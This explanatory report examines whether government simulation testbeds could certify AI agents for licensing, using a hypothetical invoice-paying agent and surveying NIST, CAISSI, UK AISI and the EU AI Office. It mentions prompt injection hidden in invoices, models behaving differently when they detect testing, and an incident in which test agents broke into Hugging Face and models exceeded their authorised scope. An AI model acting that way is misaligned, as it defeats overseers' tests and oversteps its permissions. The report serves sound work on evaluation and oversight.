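# Government-run simulation testbeds for certifying advanced AI before release: feasibility, validity and limits

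## What a government testbed is, and what a licence would ask of it

A government-run simulation testbed for artificial intelligence is a facility where a public body runs an AI system in an artificial setting before its release and records what the system does. The setting may be a mock company network, a set of imitation software tools or a population of simulated customers. *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), describes a testbed more loosely as a facility where subject-matter experts carry out rigorous evaluations. The artificial setting matters most for AI agents, which take a series of actions through software tools, such as sending mail, editing records and moving money. A tester cannot judge these systems from written answers alone. Some proposals would make release depend on the test result, so a developer would need a licence, a legal permission,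 before putting an advanced system on the market. The United States has no such licence. Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that the federal framework for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary.

Suppose a developer wants to sell several thousand companies an agent that manages supplier accounts and pays invoices. The agent reads invoices that arrive by e-mail, compares each with the purchase order and the delivery note, changes a supplier's bank details when the supplier asks in writing, and releases the payment. The developer applies for a licence. Before any real company's money is at stake, the licensing authority wants to know, roughly, whether the agent will send money to the wrong people. Every customer would run much the same system, so a weakness that a fraudster found at one company would probably exist at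 the others.

### Benchmarks, simulators, testbeds, ranges and sandboxes

The terms for places where such an agent might be tested are not interchangeable. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) sorts these places by the evidence each can yield.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. For the invoice agent, it might be a thousand old invoices, each marked beforehand as payable or not, scored by the percentage the agent gets right. This is good for comparing two agents on one narrow skill. It is little guide to how an agent would handle a working day, because its answers don't affect later tasks, and invoice 501 is the same whether the agent paid the previous 500 or refused them all.

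In a simulator, the agent's actions have consequences. If it pays a supplier twice, the balance falls, and the simulated supplier may or may not write back. Testers can run the same month hundreds of times with small changes, and nobody loses money. But they are observing behaviour in a model of the world, and Singh and colleagues argue that a simulator cannot support claims about the real one without calibration, a statement of uncertainty and evidence that results transfer.

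A testbed is a fixed, instrumented set-up in which systems of one class run under the same conditions and leave the same kinds of record. It may contain a simulator, and a benchmark may run on it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute, has long experience with physical testbeds, and its *Research Testbeds* describes a dozen. In its fire laboratory, engineers expose real-scale structures to fire and mechanical load. In its broadband testbed, researchers run radar, mobile-phone and Wi-Fi systems side by side in shielded chambers to see whether they interfere with each other. These testbeds use real fire and real radio waves, but much of what surrounds an invoice agent is people, such as suppliers, clerks and occasionally fraudsters, whom a testbed has to imitate.

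NIST also has an AI testbed, but it is closer to a benchmark than to a simulated world in which an agent can act. NIST (2026) announced its AI Technology Evaluation in July as a "sequestered testbed environment". NIST tests submitted models on unpublished data that their developers cannot have trained them on. The evaluation opened with three tests and results for one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* says the tests cover quantum dots, genomics data and events in video, and warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

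Cyber ranges, an older kind of installation used in security, are mock computer networks for practising attack and defence. NIST's *Cyber Ranges* describes an imitation of an organisation's network, tools and applications, connected to an imitation internet with its own traffic, web pages and e-mail. Most ranges train people, but an AI agent can take the trainee's place or be the target. Testers could then watch what happens when an intruder takes over a supplier's mailbox and uses it to write to the invoice agent. The range can record such an attack in great detail, but unless it includes a mock bank, testers can't learn whether the victim could have recalled the money.

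A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a regulator lets a firm try out a product for a limited time under supervision, sometimes on real customers. It need not involve simulation. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, traces the idea to British financial-technology regulation in 2016. Under the EU AI Act's *Measures in Support of Innovation*, every member state must have at least one AI sandbox, on its own or jointly with others, by August 2027. A firm that leaves a sandbox receives a report, which it may later use as evidence that its system complies with the law. From a supervised trial of the invoice agent at five volunteer companies, a regulator would learn things that no mock company could show, such as what clerks do when the agent overrules them, but little about attacks that nobody attempted during the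 trial. Singh and colleagues say the usual mistake is to treat participation as technical validation or a certificate.

### Test, certificate, licence

Two more steps separate a test result from a legal permission, and in most industries different bodies take them. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in NIST's primer *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, follow the international vocabulary. Testing determines some characteristic of a product by a specified procedure, and it "does not include an attestation". An attestation is a statement, made after a review of the evidence, that the product fulfils stated requirements. It is called a supplier's declaration if the manufacturer makes it, and a certification if it comes from a body independent of both manufacturer and user. Carnahan and Phelps reserve the supplier's declaration mostly for cases where a faulty product would do little harm, or where the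 authorities can punish the seller and remove the product from the market.

A certificate is not legal permission to sell a product. The US Energy Star label, for example, rests on third-party certification, but the programme is voluntary and manufacturers may lawfully sell appliances without the label. A licence requires a body with the legal power to refuse it. Such bodies often rely on others to do the testing. The Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent laboratories to test children's products, and backs the tests with penalties, market surveillance and recalls. The Federal Communications Commission requires private bodies to certify radio transmitters and later recheck samples of the products they certified. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognises and audits private laboratories that test workplace equipment.

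NIST's role is to measure, not to license. *U.S. Standards System* describes the agency, founded in 1901, as non-regulatory and as the country's national metrology institute. NIST also runs a voluntary programme that accredits testing and calibration laboratories. Its AI testing centre, called CAISI until autumn 2026 and now CAISSI, has a similar mandate. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and help with voluntary standards. Nothing on the list would let the centre approve or forbid a release. Even for the small AI testbed described above, NIST states that it does not approve, recommend or endorse any product. If the invoice agent needed a licence, NIST could supply methods and measurements, but a new law would have to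 give NIST or another agency the power to refuse the licence.

Certification also needs a requirement to certify against, and for AI agents this is largely missing. In Carnahan and Phelps's example of a water pipe, a performance standard states the pressure that the pipe must withstand and the method for testing a sample, and leaves the material to the manufacturer. Nobody has agreed on a comparable figure for an agent that pays invoices, or on how to measure it. NIST writes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations are "only beginning to emerge", and its proposed general standard on AI testing would offer a framework without prescribing particular methods. A certifier that tested the invoice agent today could report what it did, but would have trouble saying what requirement it had met.

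Another of their examples is a coffee pot. A standard that covers only the electrical safety of the cord does not establish that the pot is safe, because the heating element can fail too. An AI model is like the cord in that it is only one part of the product. The companies would buy the model together with its instructions, its access to the bank and its rules about which payments a human must approve. A certificate would have to cover this whole combination, the system under test.

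### Six links between the system and the decision

For a test to justify a licence, six things have to go right, roughly in the order in which the work proceeds.

| Link | What must hold | For the hypothetical invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Testers can run and examine the system that customers will get. | They have the same model version, instructions, payment tools and approval rules that the companies would buy. |
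| Environment | The artificial world resembles the real one in every respect on which the claim depends. | Simulated suppliers send duplicates, dispute amounts and change banks about as real ones do. |
| Containment | Nothing that the system does in the test can affect anything outside it. | No payment order reaches a real bank, and no e-mail reaches a real supplier. |
| Measurement | The records capture the behaviour in question, and the scoring tells good conduct from bad. | Logs tie each payment to the documents that the agent had read when it paid. |
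| Inference to deployment | There are good grounds to expect the tested behaviour in real use. | Results from a few mock companies hold for thousands of real ones. |
| Decision | A body with legal power applies a threshold that it set beforehand. | The authority has settled what rate of misdirected payments would lead it to refuse. |

Singh and colleagues, writing from an engineering perspective, give a similar list of six kinds of assumption needed to get from a test result to a claim about deployment: fidelity, coverage, observability, containment, transfer and governance. Fidelity and coverage belong to the environment in the table, observability to measurement, transfer to the inference, and governance to the decision. Access is not on their list. It should be counted separately here because an engineer testing a system usually already has it, whereas a government depends on the developer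 to hand it over.

They also propose a set form for stating results. Testers report that a system satisfied some property over the scenarios they actually ran, and they specify the apparatus, assumptions, interventions, measurements and uncertainty. The result supports a claim about deployment only as far as the assumptions justify extending it. For the invoice agent, testers might report that, in a mock wholesaler with 300 simulated suppliers, it refused all 200 forged requests to change bank details. The authority needs to know whether the agent will refuse such requests at the companies that buy it. More runs in the same mock wholesaler would make the test result more certain, but they would not make it any more certain that the result applies to those companies. One faulty part of the argument is enough to undermine the conclusion, since better containment does not make up for unrealistic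 suppliers.

### What it can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards hold

Whether the agent is safe with money depends on three questions that need different tests. The first is about capability, such as whether the agent could forge a convincing bank letter or find a way around its own payment limit. The second is about propensity, such as whether the agent, left to itself at the end of a busy month, pays doubtful invoices to clear the queue. The third is about safeguards, such as whether the approval rule still stops the payment if someone hides an instruction to the agent in the small print of an invoice.

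Capability is the easiest of these to certify. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A handful of clean successes is strong evidence of that. The artificial setting also matters less, because an agent that can forge a bank letter in a mock company can very likely forge one in a real company. A finding that the agent cannot do something is much less reliable. The same framework separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it), and a poor performance may only mean that the testers gave poor instructions. Testers can write better instructions, allow more time and add tools, which evaluators call elicitation. Each attempt that still fails makes the negative finding somewhat more credible.

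The measurement theory differs as well. In the simplest form of item response theory, the statistical model behind many school examinations, the probability that a subject with ability θ solves a task of difficulty b is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

In the capability model, a system has an even chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and more ability always improves that chance. A tendency, however, can be too weak or too strong. An invoice agent with too little caution pays a forged invoice, and one with too much pays no invoices at all. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the model to propensities, with the ordinary capability model as a special case, and tests it on four of them: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Among systems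 with similar capabilities, differences in these tendencies led to predictable differences in task performance. Capability scores could therefore fail to show that one invoice agent would serve its customers quite differently from another with the same scores.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends this work to more traits. Each test item has an interval on a scale from −3 to +3. The testers use system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any task, to push the model along the scale, and estimate its propensity from how its responses fall relative to the intervals. The method relies on instructions being able to shift a model's tendencies. This complicates licensing, because a measured propensity belongs to a model under particular instructions, and several thousand companies will each want to write their own.

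Elicitation also does not help measure a system's tendency to misbehave. Pressing a system to do its utmost is a fair way to find out what it can do, but pressing it to misbehave changes the tendency the tester wants to observe. The tester has to leave the system alone in conditions like those of ordinary use and count how often it goes wrong, so realism matters far more than in a capability test. The misconduct may also be rare, and the system may act differently if it can detect that it is being tested.

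Certifying a safeguard means claiming that no attacker with a given level of skill, time and access will get through it, but attackers choose their methods after the certificate is issued. If a government team spends three weeks sending the invoice agent poisoned invoices and none are paid, the test shows that this team failed in three weeks. That is useful to know, and a certificate could perhaps state it in those terms, much as a pipe standard states a pressure, although attackers, unlike water, will look for weak points.

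Testing one version of a system will often not answer all three questions. Edwards (2026) reported in May, in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, that developers frequently give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. This is sensible when testing for dangerous capabilities, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. But testers cannot use a version without safeguards to check whether those safeguards work, and it may behave differently from the product on sale. For the invoice agent, the authority would need both the version without safeguards and the finished one, and would have to keep the two sets of results separate.

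## Which agencies could run one, and what they are given to test

The Commerce Department's centre at NIST is the US public body closest to running such a testbed. It already tests models before their release, and five large developers have agreed to supply theirs. But the developers take part voluntarily, and a June 2026 executive order gave the key decision in the federal framework to an intelligence agency. The centre's British counterpart has far more money, and the EU's AI Office has legal powers that both lack.

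### The centre at NIST and its agreements

The centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026. The last change seems to be a matter of vocabulary, as the centre still tests the same kinds of system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the president signed a directive replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch.

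CAISI's access to models depends on agreements with individual companies. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to August 2024, and adds that the centre later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The centre's capacity is hard to infer from that number, because the agreements cover post-release assessments and other research as well as pre-release tests, and the announcement doesn't break down the total or indicate how long an evaluation takes.

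A developer that has not signed an agreement with the centre has no obligations to it before releasing a model. After release, the centre can test any model it can download or buy access to. NIST reports that in April 2026 the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose developer publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. There is good reason for secrecy, since a test of whether a model can help someone attack a power grid may have to contain grid details that the government would not want to publish. But secrecy also makes the results less useful for certification, because customers and outside scientists cannot check how the testers reached them. Unclassified testing was also fairly closed from the start; the Congressional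 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

The centre also has a less noticed memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI. This arrangement may matter more for a licence than the better-known ones, because a purchaser can turn down a product without any new law. If the invoice agent did badly in a test, the government could decline to buy it for its own accounts departments, although private companies could still buy it.

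### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Its third section sets up a procedure for models with strong hacking abilities. The Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security first develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that reaches the benchmark's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence service within the Defense Department, decides whether a model qualifies and must consult several other officials, none of them from NIST. NIST has only a consulting role in the design of the procedure, through the Secretary of Commerce.

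The second part, which concerns developers, is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the two sides choose together. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. This early access is meant to let a bank or a water utility, for instance, use the model to find and repair its own weak points before criminals get hold of the model.

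In the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, and the public may have to wait longer. Breaking Defense (2026) instead described it as the 30 days before publication. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

Breaking Defense also wrote that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the order requires the benchmarking whether or not they cooperate. That is true of the benchmarking itself, but less so of unreleased models, which the NSA cannot run unless someone provides them.

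The order attaches no penalty to a high score, so a developer may lawfully release a model the day after it reaches the threshold. The last clause of the section states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Strictly read, this leaves Congress free to create a licence by statute and does not affect any powers agencies hold under other laws. The administration has used compulsion outside the framework. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

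The agencies finished the framework by the August deadline, as Stanciuc reported, but CBS News (2026) found on 10 September that the White House had still not published it. Outsiders could therefore read the order but not the terms on which developers take part. The benchmark and its threshold are classified in any case, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model has crossed the threshold, and the order provides for sharing assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

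The Congressional Research Service warns that the framework could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. It also notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and doesn't specify what resources the benchmarking needs. The criteria are too narrow for the invoice agent. The NSA would test whether the underlying model can break into a bank's network, but the benchmark doesn't cover whether the agent pays forged invoices. An agent could therefore pose no hacking threat and still lose its customers a great deal of money.

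### Who checks the NSA

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a paper from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body equipped to catch errors. If the benchmark left out an important kind of attack, the people who made that mistake would also be the ones applying the benchmark.

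Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from among its federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which work for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure facilities and cleared technical staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu concedes that adding an assessor takes time and money but considers this manageable because the contracts and buildings already exist. A second proposal would have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, which the order leaves undefined.

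The plan would make the assessors independent of developers, but less so of the NSA, since both the assessors and the NSA would answer to the Defense Department. A research centre that depends on the department's contracts may hesitate to tell the department that its benchmark is poor. Still, a second technical team would probably find mistakes that the first had missed, even if both had the same funder.

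A certifier is supposed to be independent of both the manufacturer and the user, but the federal government is itself a large user of AI. Three days after the order, the president issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which the Congressional Research Service quotes as directing agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The service also expects reviewers to probe submitted models for both offensive and defensive uses. An agency looking for a good hacking tool will want to run many of the same tests as an agency deciding whether such a tool is too dangerous to sell, but the two may want different results.

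### A small centre without a director

CAISSI has little money for this kind of work. In November 2026, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. British figures roughly match that ratio. Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία* reports that UK AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million and that the British government committed £240 million to it in 2025.

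If a licensing law brought the centre 100 applications a year, $10 million would allow at most $100,000 for each, since it would also have to fund the centre's work on standards. That might cover a few weeks of work by a small team, but hardly the building of a mock company for each kind of product. The computing needed to test a single agent over thousands of long tasks is also expensive.

Leadership has been unstable too. The centre's director was hired and fired within days in April, according to the Associated Press, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since doubled as acting director. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped making its reports on AI systems public. The centre still seems to publish some work, since NIST has announced guidance from it, under its new name, on preparing for incidents during training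 and evaluation. But that guidance is advice for developers, and a certifier would need to issue public reports on how particular systems behaved.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics in the article fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The second view has some merit, because Executive Order 14409 gave the measurement institute only a consulting role, and the centre has little influence to lose if nobody in power reads its findings. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

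The bargain might be worth making for research and advice. It is more doubtful for certification, because a certificate is useful only if customers and courts believe the certifier would have refused it to a bad product. An informal reporting line is a particular problem here. If Congress wrote into law who may see a draft result and who may change it, outsiders could at least check whether officials had followed the rules.

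The government's role has become no clearer since. In September, companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord promised to hire outside auditors. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported on 4 December that they were to do so by the end of the year, and that an oversight committee was to meet by 31 January 2027. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights group that works on technology, asked in the Associated Press article what part government testing plays if companies are to set up their own evaluations or pay others for them. The government could test the auditors, as the Occupational Safety and Health Administration does with private laboratories. This would need fewer staff than testing every product, but they would have to be good enough to notice a bad audit.

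### NIST's sealed tests of image analysis

Another part of NIST runs the AI Technology Evaluation, a separate programme that is more open than CAISI's work. All three of its opening tests are image-analysis tasks for large vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Data providers contribute an original, unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, and learn how well leading models do the task. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others.

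The road map has four phases, from "a very limited number" of additional tests and models to a continuous programme. NIST eventually aims for hundreds of tasks and datasets, full automation and enough security for sensitive but unclassified data. It gives no dates for the phases, which depend on capacity and how many people take part. It also plans a public leaderboard that names each model and gives the uncertainty of its scores.

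This is some way from safety certification. The models are tested without tools, money or any opportunity to deceive anybody, and no minimum score is required to sell one. If the developer of an invoice agent submitted its underlying model, a high score on images of quantum dots would not bring the agent any closer to a licence.

The programme does exercise some of the administrative procedures that a certifier would need. NIST has to accept confidential data from one party and a confidential model from another, test models in order of arrival, and publish comparable results under rules known to everyone in advance. An agency would have to learn to do all this before it could run a mock company, and mistakes do less harm in a test on quantum dots than in one that decides a commercial licence.

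### Britain, Brussels and the Energy Department

UK AISI has more money than CAISI but no more power to demand a model. Developers give it access voluntarily, and another government can interfere with this. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until the United States had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes Politico's report to a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

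The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* repeats the official's explanation that the companies were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The request had uneven effects. UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic had not provided Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of US organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

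The administration reportedly dropped the request. The Telegraph reported this on 11 October, and Reuters covered its report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Neither the companies nor the president's representatives had commented, so the Telegraph is the only source for the reversal. Even if its report is right, a British licence that depended on UK AISI's tests would have left applicants under pressure from Washington not to submit their models for more than two weeks.

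The EU has gone further in law. Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand technical documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. It can also evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to show whether the provider complies or if there is reason to investigate a serious risk across the Union. It can require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

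The AI Office has powers to investigate and correct, but no procedure for approving models one by one before release. A provider can put a general-purpose model on the market without waiting for the office to test it. If a model was already causing concern, the office could require a reluctant developer to provide access to it, which neither UK AISI nor CAISI can do.

The US Energy Department's national laboratories are stronger than the measurement centre in computing and security. They operate some of the fastest supercomputers in the world, and the nuclear weapons laboratories have long experience of keeping secrets on isolated networks. Most of the national laboratories have the same legal form as the research centres that Liu would use as assessors. They could run a very large model on their own machines, which CAISSI could not easily do on $10 million a year. But Section 3 of the executive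 order does not name the Energy Department. The presidential memorandum lists it among the agencies that are to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, which the Congressional Research Service says could include joint testing. The laboratories would need a mandate before they could test commercial products for a licence, and they would also need people who know how an accounts department works.

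### What testers can do with each kind of access

In an agreement, "access" can mean several things. NIST's May announcement does not specify which kind of access the centre receives, and the executive order uses the word without defining it.

The lowest level is query access, in which testers send the system questions or tasks and see its responses, much as an ordinary customer would. Query access may be enough to measure how often the invoice agent pays a forged invoice, provided the testers see each step and not only the outcome. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may be correct even though the agent made a huge mistake along the way, and a tester who checks only the booking will miss it.

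Query access becomes more informative if the developer also supplies the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token, the word or word fragment that it produces at each step. The probability of a whole response y to an input x is the product of these:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Suppose the agent would approve a certain forged request once in 100,000 runs. Testers who could only watch its behavior would need 100,000 runs on average to see one approval. If the approval were a single command in a known form, testers with access to the token probabilities could compute the figure directly. In practice, the agent may write out its reasoning first, and the probability of approval then depends on that reasoning, which varies from run to run. The testers would have to sample many lines of reasoning and average the probability over them,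 which can still take much less compute than waiting for an approval to occur.

A higher level of access lets testers see the model's internal states, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a document. Testers can show the model many forged and genuine invoices, record the internal states, and use them to train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the agent later pays a forged invoice in the mock company, the classifier gives some indication of whether the model had picked up the signs of forgery. Testers can't tell this from the payment alone. An agent that missed the forgery needs better training in spotting forgeries, whereas one that noticed it and paid anyway has a different and probably worse fault. The classifier's evidence is only suggestive, because it can be responding to a feature that merely accompanies forgery in the test documents, such as an odd typeface.

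Testers who have a copy of the weights can do nearly everything, including running the model on an isolated government network, where the developer cannot see the questions, and retraining it to see how it behaves without its refusals. The isolated network is a large advantage for classified tests, because questions sent to a developer's servers may reveal what the government knows or fears. Holding the weights is also expensive, since the agency needs computers to run the model, and it creates a target for theft. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract malicious actors, and a facility that held the weights of several leading models would be even more attractive to them.

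As a compromise between these levels, the developer can keep the weights and let government staff work on its premises, or run the tests on equipment that both sides have inspected. CAISSI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data that the analyst never receives. Such tools might let a government test a model without taking a copy of it or showing the developer the test questions. The authority should decide what to ask for based on the claim it wants to make. For many questions about the invoice agent, good records and the complete product would be more useful than the weights.

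### Elicitation under a deadline

How much capability testers can elicit depends on their level of access and on time. The number of attempts can also change a result considerably. If a model solves a hacking task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving the task at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 5 per cent, one attempt gives a 5 per cent chance and 20 attempts give 64 per cent. If the threshold for a "covered frontier model" were an even chance of success at such a task, the model would be far below it with one attempt and above it with 20. A classified benchmark therefore needs to specify the number of attempts, and the time and money allowed for each, as well as the tasks.

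Testers need only query access to improve the instructions and tools. If they can retrain the model, they can also train it on worked examples of the task, which sometimes brings out an ability that no instruction would. All this takes time, and under the executive order the government has at most 30 days with a covered model before the trusted partners get it. The developer's engineers know the model best and could save the testers weeks, but they have no commercial interest in a high score on a test of dangerous abilities, particularly if it means extra handling before release.

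Attackers will not have a 30-day limit, so testers who report that the model could not do something should also report what they tried, for how long and with what access. Another laboratory can repeat or improve on a finding such as "did not succeed in 20 attempts per task, with standard tools and no retraining".

### The tested version and the released one

Many of the models that CAISI receives have reduced safeguards, but this is only the most visible way the tested version can differ from the released product. The executive order lets developers submit models that are still under development. Between the test and the release, a developer may train the model further, shorten its reasoning to save money, or add a filter that blocks certain requests. These changes need not be dishonest, and some may be a response to the test. NIST describes voluntary product improvements as one purpose of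 its agreements. But if a developer changes the product because of what the testers found, they have not tested the version that is released.

The difference matters less for some claims than others. If the unprotected model cannot carry out a cyberattack even with determined elicitation, adding a filter is unlikely to give it the ability, though further training might. But almost any change, including a new sentence in its instructions, could affect whether the invoice agent pays doubtful invoices at the end of the month.

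A licensing authority could at least check whether the model itself had changed. It could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights it tested, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This works well for a model that customers download, because they can compute the code themselves. But most customers of the invoice agent would use it over the internet and could not see which file was running. Someone would have to inspect the developer's servers, and the record would have to cover the instructions, filters and tools as well as the weights.

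Retesting after release would help too. CAISI's agreements already allow it, and the Federal Communications Commission requires similar rechecks of radio transmitters. Because a developer may change its software every few weeks, the authority would need to decide which changes require a new test and which the developer may simply report. Requiring a new test for every change would give the developer a reason to put off repairs, but requiring none could soon leave the certificate describing a version that nobody still uses.

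## How a simulated environment is built and scored

Before an agency builds a mock company to test the invoice agent, it has to choose a specific hazard, such as the agent sending money to a fraudster who poses as a known supplier. Whether the agent is safe is too general a question to build a test around. For this hazard, the builders need a mailbox, supplier records, a stock of invoices and a bank, and can probably leave out the payroll and the website.

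NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), open for comment from August to October, describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, gives the stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". For the invoice agent, the agency would write down what it wants to learn about forged requests, define what counts as a misdirected payment and build the tests, run them, and then examine what conclusions the results support.

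Marks, a risk consultant, welcomes the absence of a standard list of tests, because firms tend to turn such lists into box-ticking. A certifier has less reason to welcome it, because two laboratories could follow the method, design different tests for the same agent and reach results that nobody can compare.

The next step is to write scenarios. Suppose a packaging supplier the company has used for four years writes on the last Friday of the month to say it has changed banks. The message comes from an address with one letter altered, and a large invoice is due on Monday. The scenario writer must also specify the right response, perhaps to hold the payment and call the number already on file. Some scenarios should contain genuine requests, because otherwise an agent that refused every change of bank details would get full marks.

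Past incidents are a good source of test scenarios. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI wrote an evaluation of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. By the company's own figures, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This result is encouraging about incidents of that kind, but it is weaker evidence about kinds that nobody has seen yet, because OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong when it released Astra.

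### Four ways to build the world

The builders can install working copies of real software on isolated machines and fill them with invented data. WebArena (2023) did this with a web shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system. Its best agent, based on GPT-4, completed about 14 per cent of the tasks, compared with 78 per cent for people. Later projects combined such programs into simulated workplaces, such as TheAgentCompany (2024), which imitates a small software firm and includes simulated colleagues whom the agent can message. To test the invoice agent this way, the builders would run the same accounting program that the customers use, including its faults.

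A language model can also imitate the tools. In ToolEmu, another project from 2023, the tester describes a tool in words and a second model generates its replies. If the agent requests a €4,000 transfer, the second model returns a plausible confirmation. This makes it easy to test an agent with dozens of tools that nobody has built, but human reviewers judged only about 69 per cent of the failures ToolEmu flagged to be genuine. The simulated replies may also be inconsistent, so a balance checked an hour later may not reflect the transfer. In Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, one model simulates both the user and the tools. Such methods are useful for searching widely for bad conduct, but they are a poor basis for a certified error rate.

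Cyber ranges are mock networks of real operating systems and services running on virtual machines. Physical simulators calculate how bodies move and collide. Testing a warehouse robot would require one, but testing the invoice agent would not.

| Method | What it represents well | What it leaves out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working copies of software | The way real programs respond, including their faults | Other companies' systems, such as the bank's, and most of the people | Engineers who install the programs, fill them with consistent data and reset them after each run |
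| Tools imitated by a language model | A great variety of tools and situations, including rare ones | Exact bookkeeping and the real tool's limits | Little to build, but a model call for each action and people to weed out false alarms |
| Cyber range | Long attacks across many connected machines | Usually defenders, real users and old clutter | Months of specialist work for each range |
| Physical simulator | Motion and collisions that follow known laws | Whatever the equations omit, such as wear, dirt or odd materials | Measurements on the real machine to set the parameters |

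A mock company for the invoice agent would probably mix these methods. It could use a working copy of the accounting program, an ordinary program that simulates the bank with a strict ledger, and a language model that writes the suppliers' e-mails. The builders then connect the agent's tools to this environment. The mock payment tool should accept the same commands as the real one and apply the same limits, delays and approval rules. If it rejected payments above €10,000 and the real tool did not, the test would miss the most expensive mistakes.

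### UK AISI's cyber ranges

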